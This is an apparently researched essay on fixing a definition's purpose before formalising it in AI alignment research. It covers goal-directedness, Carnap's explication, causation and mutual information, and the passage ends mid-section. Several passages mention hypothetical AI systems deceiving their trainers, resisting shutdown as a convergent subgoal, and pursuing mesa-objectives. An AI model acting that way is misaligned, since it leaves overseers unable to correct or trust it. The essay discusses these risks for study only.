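# Deciding what a definition is for before formalising it in AI alignment research

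## What it means to fix the use of a definition first

AI alignment is the technical problem of getting highly capable AI systems to produce the outcomes their makers want, and only those. Much of its vocabulary comes from ordinary speech, including "goal", "agent", "deception" and "abstraction", and two researchers can argue at length before noticing that they mean different things by the same word. One remedy is a formalisation, a mathematical definition that serves as a precise version of an informal concept.

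Goal-directedness is a typical case. Informally, it is the degree to which a system's behaviour is aimed at an outcome. A person packing for a trip is highly goal-directed and a rock is not at all, while a thermostat is hard to place. The concept matters because several arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that a future system will pursue goals persistently, and nobody can check these arguments closely until "pursue" has a precise meaning.

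A definition can be precise and still be too broad to be useful. Suppose a researcher calls a system goal-directed when its policy (the rule that says what it does in each situation) maximises the expected value of some utility function (a function that assigns a number to every possible history of events). For any deterministic policy π, let the utility function u assign 1 to each history in which every action is the one π prescribes, and 0 to all other histories. A system that follows π always scores 1, the maximum, so π maximises the expected value of u. The definition therefore covers every deterministic policy, including a rock's policy of doing nothing.

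The obvious repair is to forbid artificial functions like u, which requires deciding which functions count as artificial. That depends on what the researcher wants the definition for. Anchoring is the practice of settling this purpose first. The researcher fixes the use-case, meaning the theorem, tool or design decision that the definition has to support, and only then writes candidate definitions and judges them against it.

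### Three kinds of use

Adam Shimi (2021), in *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, mentions work that illustrates each kind. Alex Turner defined power-seeking inside Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, and used the definition to prove theorems linking optimal action to power-seeking. A definition used this way has to make sense in every state of the model, but it doesn't have to be measurable on a real neural network.

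Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks, and Shimi notes that they may first have to clarify what they are searching for. If someone wants a tool that scans a network for goals, the definition of a goal has to refer to things the tool can read off the network, so an elegant definition in terms of all possible histories would not help.

An example of a design decision is whether to train a system to be myopic, which roughly means that it cares only about the immediate result of what it is doing. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, hopes that myopia would prevent a system from deceiving its overseers. To decide, a developer needs to know whether myopia excludes deception and which systems are myopic. A careful verbal definition may or may not be enough to answer these questions, depending on how close the hard cases are to the definition's boundary.

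Even researchers who agree that they want mathematics can want it for different purposes. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) identifies four arguments for an ambitious mathematical programme, championed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that seeks a deeper theory of reasoning and agency. According to the most modest argument, the work merely has some incidental value for safety. According to another, researchers must become less confused about agency before they have any hope of aligning a powerful system. The other two require an exact theory, but they differ greatly in what it must achieve. In one, the theory must let people build at least one advanced system that they understand and trust. In the other, it must predict roughly how any system will behave, even an opaque one that somebody else trained.

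A definition of goal-directedness could work for building a system but not for analysing an arbitrary network. The builder chooses the system's parts and can define a goal by pointing to the part that stores it, but the analyst has no such part to point to. Rice and Manheim add that supporters of the programme have sometimes used several of the arguments, or left it unclear which one they meant. Their survey of published and informal arguments doesn't measure how much work this ambiguity has wasted, but it suggests that people in the field commonly leave the use open, even though they care a great deal about precision.

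### How a formula replaces the idea

In 2021, Shimi described a common failure called "obsessive formalization". A researcher who is tired of muddled discussion hurries to write an ad-hoc definition, picking one formula from many that would have fitted the stated reasons equally well. The researcher then studies the formula, exploring its properties and proving its consequences. The work feels trustworthy again because mathematics offers a systematic way to check proofs. But the researcher cared about the original idea, and nobody has checked whether the formula fits it.

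Drift is a name for this gradual replacement of a concept by a formula that is easier to state or study. It can happen without an error at any step. In the example above, one could prove many correct theorems about policies that maximise some utility function and never notice that the definition covers rocks.

The evidence for drift is mostly testimony from people who have done it, so it is hard to say how common it is. Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, admits that he grows attached to any neat formalism he builds. He lists one of his own proposals about goal-directedness as an example of drift, after his colleague John Wentworth pointed out the problem. The mechanism he describes is still plausible, and it explains why more mathematical skill would not protect anyone, since that skill goes into studying the formula rather than checking whether it matches the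 idea. He advises researchers to keep trying to falsify the definition and to keep returning to the intuitions and applications that prompted it.

Shimi's second warning is against judging a formalisation by the standards of mathematics, such as complexity, which even a researcher who stays detached from the formula can do. In his experience, most useful formalisations in alignment need only basic objects, such as graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry and analysis. He concedes that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty that relies on measure theory and functional analysis, may be an exception, but he suspects this is because its applications are unusually mathematical. Advanced tools may still be essential for studying a definition once someone has it, much as number theorists use complex analysis to prove statements that a schoolchild can understand.

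Elegance can mislead in a similar way. A clean model that omits a detail important to the concept may be kept as a simplified version, but Shimi would choose the accurate model over the elegant one. His example of wasted effort on generality is rebuilding a definition for all topological spaces when it will only ever be used in ordinary Euclidean space. He thinks published work seldom makes this mistake, and worries more about newcomers, who conclude that they need very advanced mathematics to contribute at all.

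This advice is for people who already like mathematics. Shimi says it could harm researchers from philosophy and the social sciences (except economics), whose training makes them wary of formal models. He recommends that they build simple models more often.

### Deconfusion, with and without a stated use

Shimi warned in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". The term "deconfusion" comes from MIRI. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explained it as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He compared his thoughts about infinity at ten and at twenty. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. At twenty, he was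 no cleverer than the best mathematicians of 1700, who were as confused as he had been at ten, but he had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked hard to produce.

Soares also gives an example from AI. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, reasons about a Go board and not about the whole world, and intuitively this is one reason not to fear that it will take over. Some alignment difficulties seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world. Soares tries to define what it means to reason about the real world, but can't. It cannot require a system to consider reality as it literally is, since ancient humans reasoned perfectly well without any idea that physical equations describe the universe. It might require the system to contain a small representation of reality, but then he would need to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one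 and a chessboard doesn't. He suspects that the questions themselves are confused, and that researchers cannot yet state part of the alignment problem precisely.

Soares treats formalisation as the way understanding spreads. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena by intuition, but could pass on what he knew only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and compressed the intuitions into three lines. Soares argues that fields begin to build quickly once people can communicate ideas this accurately. The history is suggestive, but he picks his cases from the successes. Maxwell also had Faraday's observations to work from, and a researcher trying to formalise the goals of systems that don't exist yet has much less to work from.

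Shimi keeps Soares's idea and adds a condition. He defines deconfusion as reducing a confusing idea to better-understood ones "with an application in mind". He looks for the version of an intuition that helps with the application and gives up the search for the concept's essence. He compares this to programming, where someone writing a function out of curiosity will accept code that would be too hard to maintain at work. He interprets "application" broadly enough to include curiosity.

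Once the use is fixed, a researcher can also ask how precise the result has to be. Shimi's list of acceptable results starts with a formal definition that leaves just the right amount of freedom. It then goes down through families of formal definitions, explanations in terms of simpler concepts and lists of examples to stories, such as Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, a narrative of how alignment might fail. Shimi judges each result by whether it fits the initial intuitions and whether it helps the application. Putting a concept into a program requires a formal definition, but explaining a risk may not, and Shimi points out that the field got a lot of use out of ideas such as deception and myopia before anyone had formalised them.

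One commenter disagreed with Shimi's warning, arguing that a person who truly understands a concept should need little further effort to formalise it, and that being unable to do so is a sign of remaining confusion. On this view, a formalisation can be worth writing even if nobody will use it, just as one might write a useless program to find out whether one understands the idea behind it. Formal work that looks premature may be part of this checking. Shimi accepted almost all of this, including that a person who fully understands a concept should be able to write it down as a model or a program, but he said that partial understanding is often enough for the purpose at hand.

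That leaves less disagreement than there first seemed to be, but the commenter's test has a limit. Failing to formalise a concept is some evidence of confusion, but succeeding is much weaker evidence of understanding, because a precise formula may capture the wrong thing, as the definition that admitted rocks did. The commenter allowed for this by requiring that the essence of the original concept be evident in the result, though someone still has to judge whether it is, which can't be done by mathematics alone.

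### Older versions of the practice

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a very similar procedure called explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. It begins with examples and informal explanations that pick out the intended context and purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he then judged the replacement by four criteria, all matters of degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept to take over its intended uses, more exact, and fruitful, which for Carnap meant above all that it can be used to state many laws or generalisations. The fourth criterion is simplicity, which decides between candidates that do equally well on the other three. His standard example is the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales. Biologists narrowed it because the new concept was more useful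 to them, and Carnap thought this well worth the loss of similarity. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, notes that fishmongers can go on using the old concept.

Carnap also allowed several replacements for one word, and his treatment of confirmation shows why that matters. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is now likely, so that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds some threshold, or that E has made H more likely than it was, so that P(H | E) > P(H). If a test result raises the chance of a rare disease from 1% to 10%, it confirms the diagnosis in the second sense but, with a threshold of 50%, not in the first. A doctor needs the first sense to decide whether to operate and the second to judge whether the test was informative. Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation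 together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap, who had himself confused the two senses in parts of his first edition, could trace this absurdity to mixing them.

Brun reserves the word explication for concepts that serve a theory, and treats it as one branch of a wider practice of re-engineering concepts for some purpose. An alignment theorem fits Carnap's model well enough, but tools and design decisions belong to the wider practice, which philosophers now usually call conceptual engineering. In *What Is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, David Chalmers ranks the question of what a thing should be above that of what it is. But he starts by looking up definitions of engineering, and arrives at a definition of conceptual engineering as "designing, implementing and evaluating concepts". The forum essay *Conceptual Engineering*, by the pseudonymous Suspended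 Reason, criticises him for this, arguing that an engineer would have started from the problem.

The best-known objection to Carnap is close to the worry about drift. Peter Strawson complained in 1963 that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the typical philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing of value is lost when they disappear. *The Old Problem Problem*, a recent article on the dispute, holds that the objection still lacks a fully satisfactory treatment. Carnap's answer seems to have less force in alignment, because a dangerous system is still dangerous if a new definition leaves it out.

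Joseph Halpern's work on causation is an example of repeated adjustment. With Judea Pearl, he developed a definition of actual causation, which is what it means for one particular event to have caused another. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw was plainly the cause, yet the bottle would have broken without it because Billy's rock was on its way. Definitions in this family therefore test the effect of removing the cause while holding some other facts fixed. Critics kept finding counterexamples, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule so that the test can hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so the definition correctly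 identifies her throw as the cause.

Halpern intends his definition of causation partly for legal uses, such as helping a jury, but it fits those uses less well. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of his book *Actual Causality* observes that a formula that works for mechanical examples can clash with intuition in law and everyday life, where moral judgements get mixed in. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood, in an interview with Suspended Reason, praised the way Halpern handles this sort of difficulty. Halpern starts with a core idea, expects the problem domain to constrain the precise version further, and accepts a result that looks odd beside ordinary language if it works better in that domain. Anchoring in the strict sense starts with the domain instead. Shimi at first preferred Halpern's order for goal-directedness, but later decided that he had been wrong to put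 the applications off.

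## Turning a use into constraints: goal-directedness

Shimi approached goal-directedness in two ways in 2021 and wrote publicly about both attempts. At the start of the year he took the forward approach, which means defining a concept from intuitions about it and only then testing it on the arguments that use it. Later that year he started again from the applications. Because the concept and the researcher were the same, comparing the two attempts gives a fair idea of what a stated use adds.

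### Tests that came from intuition

Shimi began with a review of the literature, which he wrote with Michele Campolo and Joe Collman. They collected what researchers in alignment, philosophy and neuroscience took goal-directedness to involve, and turned each recurring intuition into a test that a proposed definition could fail. They ended up with five:

- Goals cannot be just any utility functions. A definition must either restrict the set or treat goals as something else, such as functions of the system's own concepts.
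- The more goal-directed a system is, the better a goal should predict its behaviour, compared with a mechanical description.
- Systems that are more goal-directed should adapt more when their environment changes.
- They should also have goals with a longer timescale.
- The ability to reach the goal should matter only up to a minimum level, but efficiency (how fast the system moves towards the goal) should rise with goal-directedness.

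The restriction on utility functions blocks the argument that made a rock count as goal-directed. The test about prediction goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour better than physics or knowledge of its design does. Laurent Orseau and colleagues made this kind of comparison numerically in toy environments. Their method classified a path that ran in circles as a device's, because a simple mechanical rule explains it, and a path straight to one particular zone as an agent's.

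The timescale test, one of the five intuitions, has a different origin. It probably came from a use that nobody had written down. Outside alignment, hardly anyone thinks that a system must look far ahead to have a goal. Alignment researchers do, and the review suggests this is because the dangers that worry them, such as a system deceiving its trainers now to get its way later, only arise when the system considers distant outcomes.

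The three then applied the tests to four proposals. Dennett's idea did well but lacked a formal version, since "predicts better" might refer to accuracy, ease of computation or both. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had proposed a list of six traits, including planning and flexibility. His list also did well, but it described how goal-directedness arises more than what it leads a system to do. They found the other two proposals more promising. One counts a system as goal-directed when the most efficient way to describe its behaviour is as maximising a utility function.

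The other, by Vanessa Kosoy, is completely formal. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ (a set of initial probabilities for how the world might be) such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces its argument, and D measures how far ζ departs from a standard prior ζ₀ that favours simple worlds. Roughly, the goal has a short description, and any policy that serves it as well as π does needs a description at least g bits longer. This solves the problem of the rock, because its policy of doing nothing serves any goal as well as itself and takes only a few bits to describe, so its g can't be more than a few bits.

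The reviewers liked that Kosoy's definition ties goal-directedness to efficiency, noted that it leaves out timescale, and thought it too compressed to judge fully. Their comments don't settle whether a system with a high g would resist shutdown. Rohin Shah, whose posts had started the discussion of goal-directedness in alignment, raised a similar worry after reading a draft. He thought the section on prediction captured what people mean by goals, but he wanted a definition in order to understand AI risk, and he doubted that this one would reveal much about it.

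A reader of the published review suggested looking for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and rejecting the arguments if there isn't one. Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to prove that no definition works. He preferred to formalise the cluster of ideas that people seem to have in mind and then check whether the arguments hold for it. He accepted that he was betting on the cluster being representative.

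### A formula for each intuition

Shimi next wrote formulas for most of the tests in his post *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, he later listed this proposal as an example of drift.

The set-up assumes complete knowledge of how a system behaves. A program π receives observations and returns actions in a finite collection of simulated environments, and the researcher may ask what it does from any starting state, even if no real computer could compute the answer. A goal g specifies the states to reach in each environment. The goal must be simpler than the program, so that K(g) < K(π). Without this condition, one could define the goal as "wherever π ends up", and every program would achieve its goal perfectly.

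For each goal that meets the condition, Shimi assigns π four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Complexity is 1 − 1/K(g), which is higher for more complicated goals.
- Generalisation is the share of starting states from which π reaches the goal, counting only states from which some route exists. Shimi subtracts a correction for trivial goals, meaning those that random actions would soon reach anyway.
- Efficiency compares speeds. If the best policy needs 10 steps and π takes 40, π scores 0.25 from that starting state.
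- Explainability depends on how far π's actions depart from those favoured by a second policy, which reinforcement learning (training by reward) has produced for the same goal.

A system therefore gets a long table with a row for every admissible goal, instead of a single score. The formulas left two constants unset, the cut-off for calling a goal trivial and how much better than random the second policy has to be. Shimi wrote that he didn't know how to choose either. The intuitions gave no reason to prefer one value over another, and he had left the applications for later posts.

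Wentworth objected first to the title. In statistics, a sufficient statistic summarises everything in the data that bears on some question. For instance, if numbers come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the sample's mean and variance contain all its information about future draws. Shimi had argued that his four numbers bear on a system's goal-directedness, but to justify the title he would also have had to argue that nothing else about the system's behaviour could.

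His deeper objection was that the formulas were arbitrary. Take explainability. At each step, Shimi's formula looks at q(a), the value that the second policy assigns to an action a, and computes an error:

(highest available q − q of the action π took) / highest available q.

Suppose the best action has a value of 10 and π takes one worth 9. The error is 1/10. Adding 90 to every value leaves the preferences the same, because the differences between actions don't change, but it reduces the error to 1/100. The measure of how well the goal explains the behaviour has changed tenfold, although the goal and the behaviour are the same. Wentworth warned against patching this one formula. If several non-equivalent formulas all look like plausible versions of a concept, then at least one of them is wrong, and whoever picks one has only a proxy for the concept. Proxies tend to fail once somebody optimises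 for them. Here, anyone could improve the explainability score by adding a large constant.

Shimi at first defended the formulas as a way to make further questions concrete. After a private conversation, he agreed with Wentworth that his constraints left room for many different formulas.

Another reader asked how the numbers related to safety and whether a lower score was supposed to mean a safer system. The reader could see no connection between the scores and any particular failure. Shimi answered that the whole table mattered and that a system with one goal far ahead of the others on generalisation seemed more at risk, but he was still working out most of the links. I think this question is more damaging than the faulty error formula, because repairing the formula would not answer it.

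### Four applications and what they require

In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021), Shimi withdrew his earlier argument against the backward approach, which starts from the arguments or applications that use a concept and works out what they require of it. He credited Wentworth with pushing him to change his mind. He chose four applications and derived from each at least one desideratum, a property that any acceptable definition must have.

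Shimi started with convergent subgoals, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, which help with almost any final goal. Many accounts of AI catastrophe depend on them, since a system with a badly specified goal but no such subgoals would let people shut it down. For this application, high goal-directedness must be a necessary condition for convergent subgoals, so any system that has them must count as highly goal-directed, although a highly goal-directed system may lack them. Shimi could therefore look for simpler conditions that each subgoal requires, or for a condition on policies that Turner's power-seeking theorems need, and expect to find components of goal-directedness among them.

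The next application was to replace optimal policies, which researchers often use to stand in for systems with goals. They do this because the goal constrains an optimal policy as tightly as possible and the policy's long-run behaviour is easy to predict. But nobody builds optimal policies for complicated real tasks; even AlphaGo plays very well but not perfectly. Perfect play often relies on obscure details that only exhaustive search would uncover, so it can look quite different from good play. Quantilisers, a proposed type of safer system, rely on this difference. They pick at random from, say, the best 10% of actions instead of taking the best one, which is meant to produce competent work without extreme side effects.

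Shimi worried that researchers who study only optimal policies may waste time on problems that only perfect systems have, or may wait for perfect systems before looking for problems that competent ones will cause much sooner. He therefore wanted to replace optimality with goal-directedness plus some assumption about competence. This use constrains the definition, which must include competent systems that people actually build and exclude at least some policies, since a category that included every policy would be useless. He added, less confidently, that goal-directedness is more about "really trying to accomplish the goal" than about accomplishing it, and gave the example of an average chess player.

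Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective that its developers trained it on. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, argued that training can produce a mesa-optimiser, a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one used in training. Shimi found the concept confusing and also too narrow, since he expected some dangerous systems to pursue goals without explicit search. For this application, high goal-directedness must be sufficient for a system to face the problems that the paper described, and mesa-optimisers must count as goal-directed. Shimi also required the new concept to be less confusing than the old one, which concerns how well people understand the definition rather than which systems it covers.

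The last application concerns approval-directed systems, which Paul Christiano proposed. Such a system takes the action its overseer would approve of most, whereas a pure maximiser takes the action that best serves a fixed goal. Christiano and Shah both thought approval-directed systems were less goal-directed, and Shimi turned this into a requirement that they score lower than pure maximisers. A definition that only sorts systems into two classes can meet this requirement by classing pure maximisers as goal-directed and approval-directed systems as not, but a definition that allows degrees fits more naturally.

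Of the four constraints, this one has the weakest connection to a use. Shimi shared the intuition but admitted that he couldn't articulate it convincingly, so the constraint is closer to the tests in the literature review. It also doesn't follow from the constraint on convergent subgoals. Approval-directed systems may well lack those subgoals, but high goal-directedness is only necessary for having them, so a system without them could still be highly goal-directed.

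Both constraints are needed to rule out trivial definitions. If goal-directedness only had to be necessary for convergent subgoals, a definition could call every policy goal-directed, as the one that admitted rocks did. If it only had to be sufficient for the arguments about learned optimisers, a definition could call nothing goal-directed.

Together, the two constraints also imply that the arguments about learned optimisers apply to every system with convergent subgoals, which Shimi doesn't discuss. One constraint makes high goal-directedness necessary for convergent subgoals, and the other makes it sufficient for those arguments to apply. The implication looks false, because a hand-written planning program might try to keep itself running, but it has no training objective for its own objective to drift from. Either the inner-alignment constraint covers only trained systems, or no definition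 can satisfy both constraints. This problem would be easy to miss without writing down the direction of each implication.

### Testing three simple candidates

Shimi stopped at the constraints and the research ideas they suggested. The test that follows is the author's own illustration of how the constraints can reject a definition. Let G(π) be a score between 0 and 1 for a policy π, and call π highly goal-directed when G(π) is at least some threshold t. The constraints then become:

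- Convergent subgoals: if π has them, G(π) ≥ t.
- Competence without optimality: G(π) ≥ t for good but imperfect systems and for an average chess player who is trying to win, while G(π) < t for a player who picks legal moves at random.
- Inner alignment: if π came out of training and G(π) ≥ t, the arguments about learned optimisers apply to π.
- Approval: G is lower for an approval-directed system than for a pure maximiser.

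The reward that a policy obtains is a natural first candidate, but it breaks the constraints on competence and convergent subgoals. Suppose a win earns 1 and any other result earns 0, and let G be the average over 100 games against a very strong chess program. The average player tries hard but loses every game, and so does the random player. Both get G = 0, so no threshold can separate them, which breaks the constraint on competence. Weaker opponents would separate the two players, but then a policy's goal-directedness would depend on its opponent. The candidate breaks the constraint on convergent subgoals because a system that tried to prevent its own shutdown and failed every time would earn very little reward, even though the attempt is what a safety researcher wants to detect.

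If G instead measures closeness to the optimal policy, it can rank a random player above one who is trying to win. In chess, a move could count as optimal if it preserves the best result still available against perfect play, and G could be the share of positions in which π chooses an optimal move. Suppose there are ten positions. In four of them, every legal move loses against perfect play, so every move is optimal. In the other six, only one of 30 legal moves wins, and it looks so strange that the average player never chooses it. The average player therefore chooses an optimal move in four positions and scores 0.40. The random player gets the same four and finds each winning move with probability 1/30, for an expected total of 4 + 6/30 = 4.2 and an expected score of 0.42.

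Again no threshold works, and the candidate breaks the same constraint. Measuring how much each move gives away, instead of counting matches, leaves the order unchanged. The average player would rank well ahead on ordinary positions, but these are awkward because the best action may depend on details that no realistic player would find, which is also why Shimi distrusted optimal policies.

The third candidate depends on what happens inside the system. Let G be 1 if π searches through possible actions and picks the one that does best by some objective, and 0 otherwise. The average player scores 1 because she thinks a few moves ahead, however often she loses, and the random player scores 0. Both scores are right, so the chess example gives no reason to reject internal search.

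The other constraints do. A program that searches might protect itself because its search favours doing so. If we record its choice in every situation it can meet and replace the program with a table of those choices, the table behaves identically, self-protection included, but G falls from 1 to 0. This breaks the constraint on convergent subgoals. Even if the table would be impossibly large, a trained network might learn the patterns in those choices without storing each case, and Shimi expected some goal-directed systems to work without explicit search. Internal search also breaks the constraint on approval, because a system that searches for the action its overseer would like best scores 1, just like a pure maximiser.

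The average chess player is the most questionable part of this test, since Shimi included her because of his impression that trying is what counts, while the application concerns only competent systems. The case against reward still holds without her, because a good chess program that loses every game to a better one also gets G = 0. The case against closeness to the optimal policy is weaker without her, because a good enough program might find all six strange moves, and the test would then need harder positions.

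### What the delay cost and what came of the work

Shimi wrote that ignoring applications had slowed him down in two ways. He had followed tangents without being able to check whether they were relevant, and he had missed research directions that he would have seen with even a quick look at the applications. His post supports the second claim by listing twelve ideas for further work, three for each application. The evidence for the first claim is mainly his own account, though it is consistent with the effort spent on formulas that had no clear link to safety.

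The post leaves the work unfinished, and Shimi doesn't seem to have published a definition that satisfies the four constraints. A reader later asked him for a retrospective on his "old goal-deconfusion stuff", including what he had done right and wrong. Shimi replied that he could probably write one after some rereading.

Morgan Rogers began working on goal-directedness in 2022, with a grant and under Shimi's supervision. The sequence page, *Goal-directedness via explanations*, states that the definition is meant for analysing philosophical arguments for AI risk that rest on the concept. Rogers started from the idea that behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that a goal explains it better than other kinds of explanation do. A good explanation is accurate and simple, and predicts a lot. One could therefore plot the best accuracy that goal-based explanations achieve at each level of complexity,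 do the same for mechanical explanations, and compare the curves.

Simplicity is hard to define because it depends on the language the explanation is written in. Rogers gives an example with arithmetic. In a language that has "multiply by 8" and "multiply by 3" as basic operations, multiplying by 8 takes one step and multiplying by 9 takes two. If "multiply by 2" replaces "multiply by 8", multiplying by 8 takes three steps and becomes the more complex calculation, since multiplying by 9 still takes two. If the choice of language can also change whether a goal-based or a mechanical explanation is simpler, then whether a system counts as goal-directed may depend on that arbitrary choice.

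Inferring an agent's goal from its results can also go wrong when the agent lacks competence. In *Goal-directedness: imperfect reasoning, limited knowledge and inaccurate beliefs*, Rogers considers a chess player who meets much stronger opponents and loses more often than not. "Trying to lose" may then explain the results better than "trying to win". Similarly, a wasp that drowns in a trap full of sugar water would seem to want to be in the trap. Rogers adds constraints on how well the agent reasons, what it knows and what it wrongly believes to the explanation. The losing player can then be described as wanting to win but only being able to look a few moves ahead.

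False beliefs and an inability to tell things apart can explain much apparent irrationality. Suppose an animal can't tell nutritious berries worth +2 from poisonous ones worth −100. If one berry in fifty is poisonous, the average berry is worth 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.04, so the animal is better off avoiding them all. An observer who can tell the berries apart might wrongly conclude that the animal doesn't care about food.

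The danger of this remedy is that, with enough freedom to invent false beliefs, one can explain any behaviour by any goal. A player who gives away all her pieces might be trying to win under the belief that the player with the fewest pieces wins. Rogers counts the complexity of such additions against an explanation. This is the right kind of answer, but it makes the result depend even more on the measure of complexity, which was already causing difficulty. Rogers also leaves several choices for later, including which mathematical objects should represent the agent's picture of the world and what form goals should take.

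The latest instalment on the forum's *goal directedness* topic page is a long post about complexity from July 2022. The sequence page still calls the project an "ongoing attempt", and no final definition seems to have followed. The lack of one is weak evidence against anchoring, because Shimi drew up his constraints late and Rogers argued largely from examples such as the wasp and the chess player. Nobody appears to have turned the four constraints into a formula, so it is unknown whether any formula satisfies them.

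Others have continued to look for a definition of goal-directedness. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, defined a numerical measure and gave algorithms for computing it, while *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes new criteria and tests. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because it only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. If so, somebody still has to choose the model, and the constraints from a stated use are one way to narrow the choice.

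## From constraints to one definition: the test of uniqueness

A list of constraints can rule out bad definitions, as it did with three simple formulas for goal-directedness, and still allow many others. If the remaining definitions give different results in cases that matter, the researcher can't use the list to choose between them. So the next step is to ask how many definitions satisfy it.

Wentworth (2021), in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, argues that the reasons for a definition should ideally leave only one definition possible. He compares the reasons to a set of equations and the definition to their solution, an analogy he credits to Shimi. Suppose Ann is thinking of x = 6 and y = 4, but tells Ben only that x + y = 10. If Ben answers 3 and 7, he satisfies the equation but may be wrong about anything else Ann knows about her numbers, such as that both are even.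 If she adds that x − y = 2, the only solution is 6 and 4, so Ben will also be right about every other fact about the pair.

An intuitive concept is like Ann's pair. A researcher can state a few of its properties and expects it to have others that she hasn't stated or thought of yet. If only one definition has the stated properties, it must have the others too, unless her intuitions were wrong. If many definitions have them, she has little reason to expect the one she picks to have the others. This assumes that some definition matches the concept, a condition Wentworth mentions in passing.

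Researchers could instead try each formula on many problems and keep the ones that work, but there are infinitely many formulas. Wentworth writes that he has spent months manipulating symbols without making progress. He quotes the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's rule, "Never make a calculation until you know the answer", and takes it to mean that one should first know what properties the answer must have.

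### Correlation and the secret messages

Wentworth makes his case with a story about Bell Telephone, which is a fable and not history. In the early twentieth century, people want to measure how much information one variable contains about another, for example how much a noisy thermometer reveals about the temperature of an engine. The statistician Karl Pearson offers the square of his correlation coefficient,

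ρ(X,Y) = (E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]) / (σ_X σ_Y),

where E stands for the average and σ for the standard deviation. The square has three sensible properties. It is zero when neither variable carries any information about the other. If it is one, each variable determines the other. It is also symmetric, so X tells us as much about Y as Y does about X. And it is easy to calculate.

Bell then wins a military contract. The data the enemy can see must contain no information about the secret message, so the engineers design a system in which the data and the message have zero correlation. A few years later, an angry colonel reports that the enemy has been reading the messages. The engineers could also require squares, sines and other functions of the data to be uncorrelated with the message, but the list of requirements would keep growing. Claude Shannon, who works at Bell Labs, suggests using a different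 measure, mutual information, and the messages become much harder for the enemy to read.

A reader of the post gave an example of how this could happen. Let the visible data X be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the secret be Y = X². The enemy can find Y by squaring X. Yet the average of X is 0, and the average of XY is (−8 − 1 + 1 + 8)/4 = 0, so ρ = 0. Correlation measures how closely the points (X, Y) follow a straight line, and these points lie on a U-shaped curve.

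Mutual information starts from entropy, H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), which is the average number of bits needed to communicate X. If the receiver already knows Y, fewer bits may be enough, and H(X|Y) is the average number still needed. The mutual information is the saving:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

In the example, X has four equally likely values, so H(X) = 2 bits. A receiver who knows that Y = 4 needs one more bit to learn whether X is 2 or −2, and the same goes for Y = 1. Knowing Y therefore saves 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Calculating how much X reveals about Y gives the same result, because the secret Y has two equally likely values and so contains 1 bit, all of which can be learned from X.

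Wentworth points out that Pearson's reasons fit many other formulas. For example, ρ(eˣ, eʸ)², which takes the exponential of both variables before correlating them, also has the three properties. On the four-value example it gives about 0.14 instead of 0, and the three reasons give no basis for choosing between the two values. According to Wentworth, Shannon's reason fits only one formula. Anyone who agrees that information is the number of bits saved arrives at mutual information, given "a couple approximations".

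The approximations matter a little. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, but nobody can report a single toss in less than one bit. The average number of bits per toss approaches 0.47 only when the sender encodes long sequences of tosses together. So Shannon's reason leads to his formula for people who send a lot of messages.

In practice nobody can list every definition that fits a set of reasons, but a researcher can vary the choices that the reasons left open and see whether the results change. One reader imagined an engineer who rates lubricants by how quickly they run off a sloping table. If she changes the slope, the length of the table or the way she pours, she gets a different measure of slipperiness, and no simple law connects these measures. Viscosity is a better quantity for designing a bearing, partly because it doesn't depend on such details.

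Whether a definition is "ad hoc" in this sense has little to do with its rigour, since the correlation coefficient is ad hoc but precise. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth said that the infinitesimals of early calculus, which had no rigorous foundation, were at first less ad hoc than the limits that replaced them, because they were closer to the intuitions people wanted to capture.

### How much work uniqueness does

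A unique solution is easy to get if the reasons don't have to be good. Somebody could demand that information equal the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances, and only Pearson's measure would qualify. The reasons have to be ones people would accept before seeing the formula. Shannon's reason does well by this standard because people care about message length for its own sake.

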